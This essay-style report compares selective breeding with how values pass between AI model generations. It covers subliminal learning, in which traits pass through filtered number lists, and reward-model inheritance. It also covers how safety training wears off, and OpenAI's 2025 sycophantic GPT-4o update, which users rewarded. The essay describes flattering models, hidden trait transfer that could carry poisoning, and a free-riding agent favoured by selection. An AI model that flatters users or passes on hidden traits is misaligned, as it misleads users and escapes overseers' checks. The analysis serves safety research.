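In 15% of about 320,000 parent–successor pairs, the successor had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. In 23%, it had a different task. Successors also tended to list fewer languages, often only English, and their documentation was about half as long.

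A 15% rate of change does not mean that licences have a heritability of 0.85, because permissive licences make up over 60% of those reported and unrelated models often share one by chance. Siblings may also look alike because their developers used the same fine-tuning software, which writes some of the documentation automatically. Above all, a label is very weak evidence of a model's values. The study therefore measures resemblance and rate of change in labels, but it does not estimate a slope for any value.

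### The same training on different weights

Researchers can find out what weights alone pass on by giving models with different starting weights identical further training. Biologists similarly swap newborn animals between mothers to separate the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured what reward models inherit from the language models they are built on. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so its preferences can spread to every model it helps to train. Developers usually build one from an existing language model. The researchers had ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is.

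Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations.

The pattern also appeared when Christian and his colleagues trained their own reward models on the Llama and Gemma families with identical data and settings, so it doesn't depend on the different training data used by the makers of the ten models. It was hard to remove with more training. The original Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way before anyone turned them into reward models. The starting weights therefore caused the pattern, though the experiment can't show what Meta or Google did to produce it.

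An earlier analysis of the ten models attributed 27% of the variation in their word rankings to the choice of base model. This figure resembles a heritability but isn't one, because the analysis compared whole rankings instead of value scores and included only two families. Two families provide in effect only two parents, and so only two points, which a straight line would fit exactly whatever their values.

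### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also inherit a trait from another model's answers, even when those answers seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, the answer is often cats.

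Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The rank determines the number of extra weights. In their experiments the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected this by choosing the best learning rate for each rank. The effect then weakened steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student with the lowest rank named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. Penalties that kept the student close to its starting point strengthened the effect, and so did more distinct examples. With far more data, full fine-tuning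 also passed on the preference. Developers routinely use such penalties and large datasets, so the effect is not confined to low-rank fine-tuning.

The system prompt also strongly affects how often a student shows its teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues started from a Qwen model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. They trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt and 13.0% with no system prompt. Another student, trained and tested with Qwen's standard prompt, mentioned them in 20.8%.

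If the teacher mentioned wolves every time, the first student gained about 98% of the teacher's advantage over the original model under its training prompt, while the student with the standard prompt gained about 13%. These are crude realized heritabilities for the same trait, and they differ more than sevenfold because of the wording of a prompt. An auditor who tests a successor under a different prompt from the one used in its training could miss most of what it inherited.

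#### Does the student need the same ancestor?

Cloud and his colleagues believed that teacher and student must start from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small Pythia models, which exist in versions with different starting weights or a different order of training data. They also trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and by how much those students typically exceeded their own controls.

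| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Inheritance therefore does not require a common ancestor, but it is much stronger with one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests a reason. It represents a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity, and such directions carried over between two variants of one OLMo model but not between model families.

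The advantage of a common ancestor may disappear with another training method. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, student models wrote their own text and learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to each possible next word. With this method, preferences passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same one. The method is becoming more common in commercial training.

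The experimenters decided which teachers got a preference, and Tang and colleagues trained the controls the same way as the other students. Shared data or a shared developer therefore can't explain the results, so this is the cleanest evidence that models inherit traits from one another's outputs.

#### Why there is no single slope

Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from 13 stages of Pythia's pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They could describe the transfer in each pair quite accurately by multiplying one number for the teacher by one for the student. With a correction for pairs from neighbouring stages, this formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer.

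How much of a preference a teacher passes on depends on more than how strongly the teacher holds it. Teachers from early stages could have a nearly perfect preference for an animal and still pass on very little of it. In another experiment, training documents written in the first person gave the teacher a stronger preference than documents in the third person, but its students acquired less. Transfer between models of different sizes also depends on the direction. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters passed its preference to every larger model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them.

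Heritability measured on one pair of models may be wrong for the next pair, even if the trait and the test stay the same. But among teachers from a single stage, a stronger preference predicted more transfer. Measuring that relationship for a value such as honesty would show how much transfer increases with the strength of the value in the teacher.

#### Inheriting a neighbouring trait

Students don't always acquire their teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 preferences, such as a favourite colour, and measured how its student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers changed. A teacher that liked emerald could make its student favour green more than emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer, usually a similar one, gained more probability than the teacher's own.

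Breeders would call this a correlated response. A developer who checks successor models only for the trait they were worried about could miss a larger change in a related trait.

It's doubtful how far these results apply to values. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none when the trait was a more complex belief, such as that AI is superior to humans. Ordinary sentences may transmit traits better than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which teachers with a preference answered everyday instructions, and filters removed every reference to that preference. The preference still passed between different model families, though readers could often find subtle traces of it in the text.

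### Which stage of training sets a value

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on thousands of example answers, many of them written by older models. The values are readable in these answers, not hidden in lists of numbers. Most developers then add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how these two stages changed four Llama and Qwen models. At regular intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

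Fine-tuning on example answers changed the models quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72% of the relevant answers are neutral. Training on it raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, 67% of the relevant answers are supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca instead made it 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer and hardly more likely to give a neutral one.

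GPT-3.5 was thus in effect a parent of a Llama model made by another company. The Llama model inherited from GPT-3.5 through the shared data, so those data are not an alternative explanation for the inheritance. But the experiment gives no parent-offspring slope, because Bhatia and colleagues changed the dataset, not the neutrality of a series of parents, and two datasets would be too few to fit a reliable line.

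Preference training with standard datasets changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but that description is too strong because, on climate change, one method raised support by 27 points and another by 20. Both changes were larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Most of the other reported changes were between 0 and 13 points.

They suspected that the better and worse answers in these datasets differ mainly in style. To test this, they made a new dataset in which one answer in each pair supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting answers counted as better, a method called direct preference optimization raised support on immigration by 53 points. Another method, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, left support unchanged on the same data.

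This may explain why the differences between Llama and Gemma survived in Christian and colleagues' reward models. Those models learned from preference data, and if the better and worse answers expressed similar values, the training would have done little to replace the inherited ones. Training on example answers with a strong slant might have removed the differences. How heritable a value is through weights therefore depends on the kind of training that follows.

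#### Values that spring back

Later training can also undo a value. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They attribute it to pretraining using far more text than alignment training, the later stage meant to make a model safe and helpful. In their mathematical model, training on a small amount of new data disturbs what a language model learned from each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the new training would disturb the alignment about 1,000 times as much as the pretraining.

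To test whether a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one, researchers saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning. They trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backwards) and earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forwards). Training backwards gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons, though in a few the difference was tiny. This is fairly weak evidence, because the error also depends on how predictable the answers are. If later copies wrote more varied answers, training forwards would look harder even without any pull towards pretraining.

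Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training began as the safest, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up less safe than the others. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews had the same result.

The order of the models therefore reversed. Ji and colleagues did not calculate a slope, but if we treat the models before the unsafe training as parents and those after it as successors, the slope for safety was negative. A developer who chose the safest parent would have got one of the least safe successors. All these parents came from the same pretrained model and differed only in how much safety training they had, so shared data can't explain the reversal. However, few developers deliberately train successors on unsafe answers.

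The effect was stronger in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 0.5 billion, and it grew with the amount of pretraining text. These were small models even in 2024, and nobody has shown that the trend holds for flagship models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to the effects of individual training examples.

### Models with several parents

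Bhatia and Ji studied successors with one set of starting weights. Gilestro's work on sex in AI populations also measures what happens when developers combine several models, but the traits it covers are skills, such as solving puzzles, not values.

Gilestro proves that a successor trained on the average of several parents' outputs is no more likely to inherit a sufficiently rare trait than one trained on a single randomly chosen parent. With five parents, the trait is five times as likely to be present in at least one of them, but it then appears only a fifth as often in the averaged text, so the two effects cancel out. More parents help if the developer takes each trait from the parent that has it most strongly, but this requires a test that identifies that parent.

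Experiments with language models partly support this. Gilestro trained three specialists from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, each on a different family of tasks. On hard tasks, averaging their added weights gave an accuracy of 0.41, no better than the best specialist, while sending each question to the right specialist gave 0.50. But on easier tasks, merged models scored 0.87 and the best specialist 0.81, so averaging does not always dilute the parents' abilities.

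Repeated merging can greatly reduce accuracy. Gilestro followed three lineages for six generations, each learning one new skill per generation. Lineages that never merged reached an average accuracy of about 0.80. Those that had to merge with another lineage every generation fell to 0.27. Those that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 0.66.

When Gilestro introduced conflicting habits earlier or later, the timing of the collapse did not shift accordingly. The conflict had seemed a likely cause, because some tasks required "yes" or "no" and others "1" or "2" for the same kind of choice. The age of the added weights or the number of skills may matter more.

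In a separate test of 39 pairs of models, the pairs whose members confidently gave different answers to the same questions lost the most accuracy when merged. The distance between their weights predicted this loss poorly. This suggests a simple precaution for values, too. Before merging an honest model with a popular one, a developer could ask both the same awkward questions and see how often they disagree.

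Gilestro also calculates how much variety survives when each generation learns mostly from the previous one's output. If developers add m examples of real data per generation, about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original variety remains. One real example per generation preserves about 67% and ten preserve 95%, however much model-written text there is. These figures are averages over all traits, and preserving a particular rare trait takes many more examples.

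All these results compare merged models with their parents under controlled conditions, so shared developers can't explain them. They show when merged models keep their parents' advantages. But Gilestro does not report a regression slope of offspring on parents, and skills with right answers may be inherited differently from values.

### Successive commercial models

Commercial successors probably inherit through several of these channels at once, and outsiders can observe only the result. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes an audit in which language models from five providers decided whether to invest in a startup and how much. Within each study, Facchini kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's name and university to signal gender, origin and education. The audit ran in September 2025 and twice more in autumn 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

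Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs of the models. The successors of retired models had the same bias, but its size and form changed. In one case it mainly affected whether the model invested rather than how much.

The successors shared the bias of the older models, but so did models from competing companies. Similar training data could have produced the bias in each new model independently, and Facchini considers it a property of this whole class of models. Every model favoured elite founders, so the direction of the bias didn't vary and its heritability is undefined. The size did vary, but Facchini compared only four older models with their successors. With four pairs, a slope of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.61.

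Other comparisons track successive models from one company. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the guaranteed payment that a model values as much as a gamble. A model that is indifferent to risk would accept 9.49 on average, and a cautious one would accept less. The figure was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, so OpenAI's models went from cautious to indifferent to risk.

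The gap shrank by about 90% from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1. If OpenAI's training closed 90% of the gap for any parent model, the heritability of caution would be only 0.1. But a single lineage can't show this, because nobody outside the company knows how the successor to a more cautious parent would have turned out. The figures give a response, R, but no selection differential, S, and training alone could have produced the whole response.

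*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared generations of Qwen, Llama and GPT models on ten basic human values, such as security and achievement. Newer and larger Qwen models expressed more tightly clustered values than older and smaller ones. This comparison mixes the effects of size and generation, and it measures how consistent each model is rather than how closely it resembles its parent.

Unlike developers, outside auditors can't retest a model once its provider withdraws it. A year after Facchini audited four models in 2025, the providers had retired two and removed a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for elite founders had shrunk by about a fifth, which shows that even a parent model's score can change after release.

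Facchini recommends that providers attach a version record to every response. To measure heritability, auditors would also need to test each model and its successor on the same day, while both are still available.

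## Records from farms, laboratories and fisheries

Auditors of commercial models can lose access to the parent models, and developers rarely build successors from models they rejected. Biologists have often kept both the parent populations and lines bred from rejected individuals, sometimes for decades. We can use their records to check the breeder's equation in cases where deliberate selection met an opposing force, but not to estimate how heritable honesty is in a language model.

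### Milk against fertility

Since 1964, researchers at the University of Minnesota have kept a group of Holstein cows without selecting them for anything. They kept a second group under the same management and bred it for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that milk yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected group, while the selected group followed the national trend. Between 1964 and 2004, the average US Holstein's yearly milk yield rose 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, but cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. Nobody had selected for poor fertility, and feed and housing can't explain the decline because both groups shared them.

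US breeders measure fertility by daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that conceive in each 21-day period. *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) gives it a heritability of only 0.04, compared with 0.30 for milk, and a genetic correlation with milk of −0.35. Selecting cows on their milk records with an intensity of 1 lowers the pregnancy rate by about 0.54 percentage points, according to the formula for a correlated response. Selecting equally hard on their own pregnancy records would raise it by only 0.56. Selection for milk therefore harmed fertility about as much as direct selection could have helped it, because milk is much easier to measure accurately.

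The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ranks dairy animals by a selection index called net merit. A table reprinted by AgProud (2018) shows that pregnancy rate had no weight in the 2000 version and 7% in 2003. VanRaden and Seykora report that the genetic decline in fertility had already stopped in 1995, before this change. They partly credit productive life, a measure of how long cows stay in the herd, which entered the index in 1994.

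Productive life has a genetic correlation of 0.59 with pregnancy rate and is about twice as heritable. By the same formula, selecting on a cow's productive life improves fertility about 86% as much as selecting on her pregnancy rate. *Impact on U.S. Dairy*, from CDCB, the council that runs the national evaluations, dates the slowdown in fertility's decline to 1994 and the reversal to the early 2000s. So it seems that selecting on a correlated trait slowed or stopped the decline, and selecting directly on fertility then helped to reverse it.

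VanRaden and Seykora expected the 2003 index to raise pregnancy rate by one percentage point per decade, whereas the old index had no correlation with pregnancy rate. But based on their correlations, protein yield would improve about 9% more slowly and milk yield about 15% more slowly than under the old index, partly because the new index also covered ease of calving.

The weight on pregnancy rate rose to 11% in 2010 but had fallen to 2.6% by 2025, when the index also included other fertility traits. USDA (2025) expects pregnancy rate to fall by 0.2 points per decade under the current index, while conception rates, which measure success per insemination, rise by more than two points. Many farmers now synchronise their cows' breeding, so differences in pregnancy rate may partly reflect the farmer's schedule. USDA therefore moved some of the economic value from pregnancy rate to conception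 rate. A test of AI values could lose accuracy in the same way if developers changed how they deploy their models, even if no one tried to cheat.

### Faster generations with less accurate tests

Dairy breeders used to wait until a bull's daughters gave milk before judging him. In 2009, US evaluators began publishing official predictions based on DNA markers, which breeders can use while a bull is still young. VanRaden, Van Tassell and colleagues found that these predictions averaged 48% reliability, compared with 30% for predictions from the parents' records alone. Reliability is the square of accuracy, so accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.69.

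A bull with many milking daughters can have a reliability of 80% or more, which is an accuracy of about 0.89. By no longer waiting for daughters, breeders gave up accuracy to gain time. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that the average age of bulls when they fathered the next generation of breeding bulls fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. If selection intensity stays the same, yearly progress depends on accuracy divided by the generation interval. That ratio rises from 0.13 (0.89/7) to 0.28 (0.69/2.5), so the less accurate test gives more than twice the progress per year.

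The actual gains were about that large. García-Ruiz and colleagues estimate that yearly genetic progress rose by 50–100% for yield and became three to four times as fast for traits with low heritability, such as fertility. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that the average yearly gain in net merit among marketed bulls was $13 in 2000–2004, $40 in 2005–2009 and $85 from 2011. But the rise to $40 came mostly before DNA testing, so other improvements may also have contributed to the rise to $85.

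*The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared three breeds in France before and after genomic selection was introduced. Yearly gains rose by 33% to 71%, while generations became 1.7 to 2 times shorter. Dividing one by the other shows that progress per generation fell by about 10% in one breed and by a third in the Holsteins. An auditor of AI models would similarly have to choose between waiting for evidence from months of real use and acting on a quicker, less accurate test.

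Wiggans and Carrillo explain that fast selection also requires evaluators to recalibrate their predictions with new milk records, because the link between a DNA marker and a useful gene weakens as chromosomes exchange pieces over the generations. Inbreeding is another concern. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average inbreeding coefficient of North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016.

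### Choosing whole cages of hens

A hen that bullies her cage-mates may lay more eggs while the others lay fewer or die. If a farmer breeds from the best individual layers, the next generation may contain more bullies, and total egg production may fall.

In 1982, the geneticist William Muir began an experiment that avoided this problem. He housed the daughters of each cockerel together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports the results:

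| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. The number of eggs per hen housed rose 2.6-fold, mainly because the hens lived twice as long. By generation 6, the death rate was as low as the 9.1% in an unselected line that Muir kept in single cages. Because the unselected hens lived alone, they can't be used to tell whether conditions in the shared cages also improved between generations 2 and 6.

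Choosing families works because it takes into account a hen's effect on her cage-mates as well as her own laying. If a hen lays ten more eggs than average but causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay two fewer, her net contribution is 10 − (8 × 2) = −6 eggs. Her individual record shows only the +10. When the cage holds sisters, who share many of their genes, the cage total also reflects the harm that such hens do to one another.

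Experiments on other species gave similar results. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines of Japanese quail that breeders selected for weight while restricting their food. In one line, they considered only each bird's own growth, and the line gained no weight and its deaths increased. In the other, they also considered each bird's effects on its cage-mates, and the line grew heavier by 0.52 grams per hatch (standard error 0.25). *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports that selecting groups worked but selecting individuals did not for population size in flour beetles and leaf area in a small plant.

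In nature, such selection needs special conditions, which *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups* lists as small groups of close relatives, little migration between groups, and no survivors of failed groups breeding elsewhere. A breeder can impose all of these, and an AI developer could too, by running several copies of a candidate agent together and scoring the whole group. Testing each agent alone would miss any harm it does to other agents. In the game experiment with language models, selection by payoffs within one group also favoured the model that contributed least.

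### A century of maize

In 1896, the chemist Cyril Hopkins started selecting maize at the University of Illinois for the oil and protein in its kernels. Starting with 163 ears of one variety, he and his successors bred four lines, for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. *100 Generations of Selection for Oil and Protein in Corn* (Dudley and Lambert, 2004) describes the results. The original ears averaged 4.7% oil, and none had much more than 6%. After 100 generations, the high-oil line had about 20%, and the low-oil line was so close to zero that further selection could achieve little.

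After 48 generations, the breeders split each line and started selecting part of it in the opposite direction. All four reversed lines responded, so decades of selection had not used up the variation. Seven generations later, the breeders switched part of the reversed high-oil line back to selection for high oil, and its oil content rose again. One selector could thus reverse what another had achieved over many generations. If the same holds for AI values, a market that comes to prefer flattery could undo years of successful steering.

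Laurie, Chasalow and colleagues (2004), in *The genetic architecture of response to long-term artificial selection*, looked for the genes behind the changes in oil. They crossed the high and low lines at generation 70 and tested the descendants. About 50 regions of the genome, each with a small effect, accounted for about half the genetic variance. This explains how the breeders reached oil levels so far beyond those of the original ears. No founder had all the genes for high oil, but crossing plants combined genes from many founders in one line.

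### Tame foxes

Milk and maize oil are physical traits, whereas AI developers want to select behaviour. In the best-known experiment on behaviour, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. His team tested how each young fox reacted to a person who offered food and tried to touch it. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that they usually bred from no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. If tameness scores follow a bell curve, the selection intensity averaged across the sexes is about 1.7.

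By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were in the tamest class, meaning they whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. By the twentieth, 35% were. The team also gave pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between tame and aggressive females, to separate the effects of inheritance and upbringing. They estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to people.

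The experiment also became famous because some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, like many domestic animals. Belyaev's team saw these traits as by-products of selecting for tameness. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) dispute this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred them since the late nineteenth century. Some foxes there had white markings and were friendly to people long before the Siberian experiment began.

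The critique has little effect on the evidence that selection increased tameness, since the foxes in Siberia became tamer over the generations. It does weaken the claim that other traits changed as by-products of that selection, because a trait already present among the founders can become common by chance in a small population. Anyone who claims that selecting AI models for one value has changed another should therefore have scores on both from before the selection began.

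### Pike in Windermere

Outside farms and laboratories, nobody controls which animals breed. Windermere, a lake in north-west England, has one of the longest records of human and natural selection acting on the same wild population. In 1944, scientists began netting pike there every winter, catching mainly fish longer than 55 cm. Carlson, Edeline and colleagues (2007), in *Four decades of opposing natural and human-induced artificial selection*, found that the nets favoured small pike, while natural selection tended to favour large ones, perhaps because pike eat smaller pike.

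Edeline, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Trait changes in a harvested population are driven by a dynamic tug-of-war*, reconstructed the growth of 13,942 pike from rings in their bones. They adjusted for temperature, food and the number of pike, and divided the record into four periods:

| Period | Main pressures | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 to early 1960s | Heavy netting, few pike | Fell slightly |
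| 1963 to mid-1970s | Less netting, more pike | Rose quickly |
| Mid-1970s to mid-1980s | Disease killed most of the perch that pike eat | Fell slightly |
| Mid-1980s to mid-1990s | Very little netting, most pike | Rose very quickly |

Growth was slowest in pike born between 1960 and 1963, when netting was near its peak. After netting declined, growth took about ten years, or two to five pike generations, to level off at a higher rate. Edeline and colleagues conclude that netting outweighed natural selection until 1963, although the nets took only 3.3% of the pike a year on average.

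The pattern fits two opposing selection differentials, but the breeder's equation gives some reason to doubt how much of the change was inherited. Three-year-old females that escaped the nets were on average 5.2 cm shorter than those caught. Removing 3.3% of the fish would therefore lower the average length of the remaining ones by only 0.033 × 5.2, or about 0.17 cm. At a heritability of 0.3, which Edeline and colleagues take from other studies of fish, the next generation would be about 0.05 cm shorter. Even if the nets caught females of that age at three times the average rate, the next generation would be only about 0.15 cm shorter.

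Fish that live for several years are also exposed to netting more than once, but the selection differential was much smaller at later ages. Some of the change in growth may therefore be a direct response to conditions that the adjustments did not cover. The study had no unnetted lake as a control, and nobody tracked the pike's parentage.

### Why the equation fails in the wild

Even when parents are known, the breeder's equation can badly mispredict change in a wild population. In *Antler size in red deer*, Kruuk and colleagues (2002) studied deer on the Scottish island of Rum. Antler mass had a heritability of 0.33, and stags with larger antlers fathered more young, with a standardised selection strength of 0.44. The equation predicts that antlers should grow by about 0.33 × 0.44, or 0.15 standard deviations, per generation, but they found no evolutionary increase over nearly 30 years.

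The likely reason is food. A well-fed stag grows larger antlers and wins more fights for mates, but his sons don't inherit the effects of his diet. *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies of natural populations* (Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson, 2010) explains the general problem. The equation assumes that the inherited and non-inherited parts of a trait affect reproductive success equally, and in the wild they often don't.

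To see this in symbols, split the trait z into an inherited part a and a non-inherited part e, and let V_a and V_e be their variances. Suppose the two parts are uncorrelated and that reproductive success is:

w = 1 + pa + qe

Here a and e are deviations from their averages, and p and q are the effects of the two parts on success. The selection differential and the true response are then:

S = pV_a + qV_e

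R = pV_a

The breeder's equation instead predicts h²S, where h² is V_a/(V_a + V_e). If neither variance is zero, the two agree only when p = q. Suppose V_a is 1, V_e is 2 and only the non-inherited part affects success, so that p is 0 and q is 0.3. Then S is 0.6 and h² is one third, so the equation predicts a response of 0.2, but the true response is zero.

A breeder who chooses parents by their scores automatically makes p equal to q, because an extra litre of milk counts the same whether it comes from genes or from good hay. Steering on a test score also makes them equal, as long as nothing else affects which models the selector chooses. Market selection doesn't guarantee this, because buyers may be responding to a system prompt that successors won't inherit, as in the earlier example of the terse, evasive models.

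An auditor who worked out the market's selection differential from sales figures could therefore overestimate or underestimate its lasting effect, and the break-even condition iρ > m would then be misleading. Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson recommend a more direct method, which biologists call the secondary theorem of selection. It predicts the response from the covariance between reproductive success and the inherited part of the trait:

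R = Cov(w, a)

For wild animals, estimating this takes detailed family trees and a lot of data. For small AI models, a researcher could give every parent model the same further training, including the ones that sold badly, and use the successors' scores z′ in place of a. The covariance between the parents' sales and those scores would measure how much of the market's preference the successors inherit, without the assumption that p equals q.

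### Which lessons depend on genes

The century of progress in maize depended on sexual reproduction, which keeps recombining many genes of small effect. Selecting among finished AI models involves no such recombination. When Gilestro merged models in every generation, their accuracy collapsed, and the merged models did not combine the strengths of the originals. A developer who wants a model much more honest than any existing one will therefore probably have to train for honesty, because choosing the best of the current models would soon reach a limit.

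Genes also partly explain the history of milk and fertility. Ma and colleagues found 198 genes with known effects on fertility in or near the parts of the genome that selection had changed. They argue that selection for milk carried along harmful versions of some of these genes, a process called hitchhiking. Such links can last for many generations, so breeders can use a genetic correlation of −0.35 for planning. Two values in a language model may correlate only because of the data in one training run, and the next run could weaken or reverse the correlation. Developers can therefore measure correlated traits as breeders do, but they would have to estimate the correlations again for each model generation.

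Other lessons from selective breeding don't depend on genes. In chatbots, as in livestock, selecting for one trait can change others (a correlated response). A chatbot or an animal can also do harm that its individual score doesn't reflect, or succeed because of something its successors don't inherit.

Mistakes are easier to undo in models than in maize. The Illinois breeders had to wait for a new crop after each round of reversed selection, while a developer that kept its old weights can return to them at once. But going back gives up every improvement made since then, including gains in capability. A company that noticed a decline in honesty late would therefore have a commercial reason to keep building on the newer model.

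## Selection decisions on deployed AI models

OpenAI faced a selection decision in April 2025, after it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It could return to an older version, but it would lose some capability with each step back. Outsiders can often find out who made such a decision, which candidates they compared, what measure they used and what considerations favored a different choice, but they seldom learn enough to calculate a selection differential.

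### The GPT-4o update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) uses interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct how OpenAI chose an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Engineers made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried these on some of its users. One version, which employees called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

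The team responsible for the chatbot's tone also tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it relied on the positive signals from the trial, and admits that this was the wrong call.

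The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. According to OpenAI, sycophancy never came up explicitly in hands-on testing, and some testers felt only that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly accurate measure of the trait and gave it too little weight. Either way, OpenAI's release process included no formal test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

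Choosing HH was only part of the cause. The update also added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If all the finalists were trained with the new reward, training had probably made them all more flattering than the old model before anyone chose among them. Selection could then have increased the flattery further. If there were five finalists and users' preferences correlated 0.5 with flattery, the winner would on average be 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the typical finalist.

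The public reacted very differently from the users in the trial. Vocal users complained at once about absurd flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. People mocked the flattery once it became a public story, but they liked it when they compared answers or decided whether to come back, much like the simulated audiences that rewarded dishonest sales pitches. A company that measures only those choices will select for flattery.

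OpenAI replaced its most flattering model with the version just before it, a late-March model called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains over earlier models in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination to track progress, and only other safety tests could block a launch. It then changed its release rules, promising that behaviour problems could also block a launch, even when trial results looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. In breeding terms, it replaced an index, in which popularity could make up for flattery, with a minimum standard. The new rule will help only if testers notice the problem and managers listen to them.

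### Retiring a popular model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

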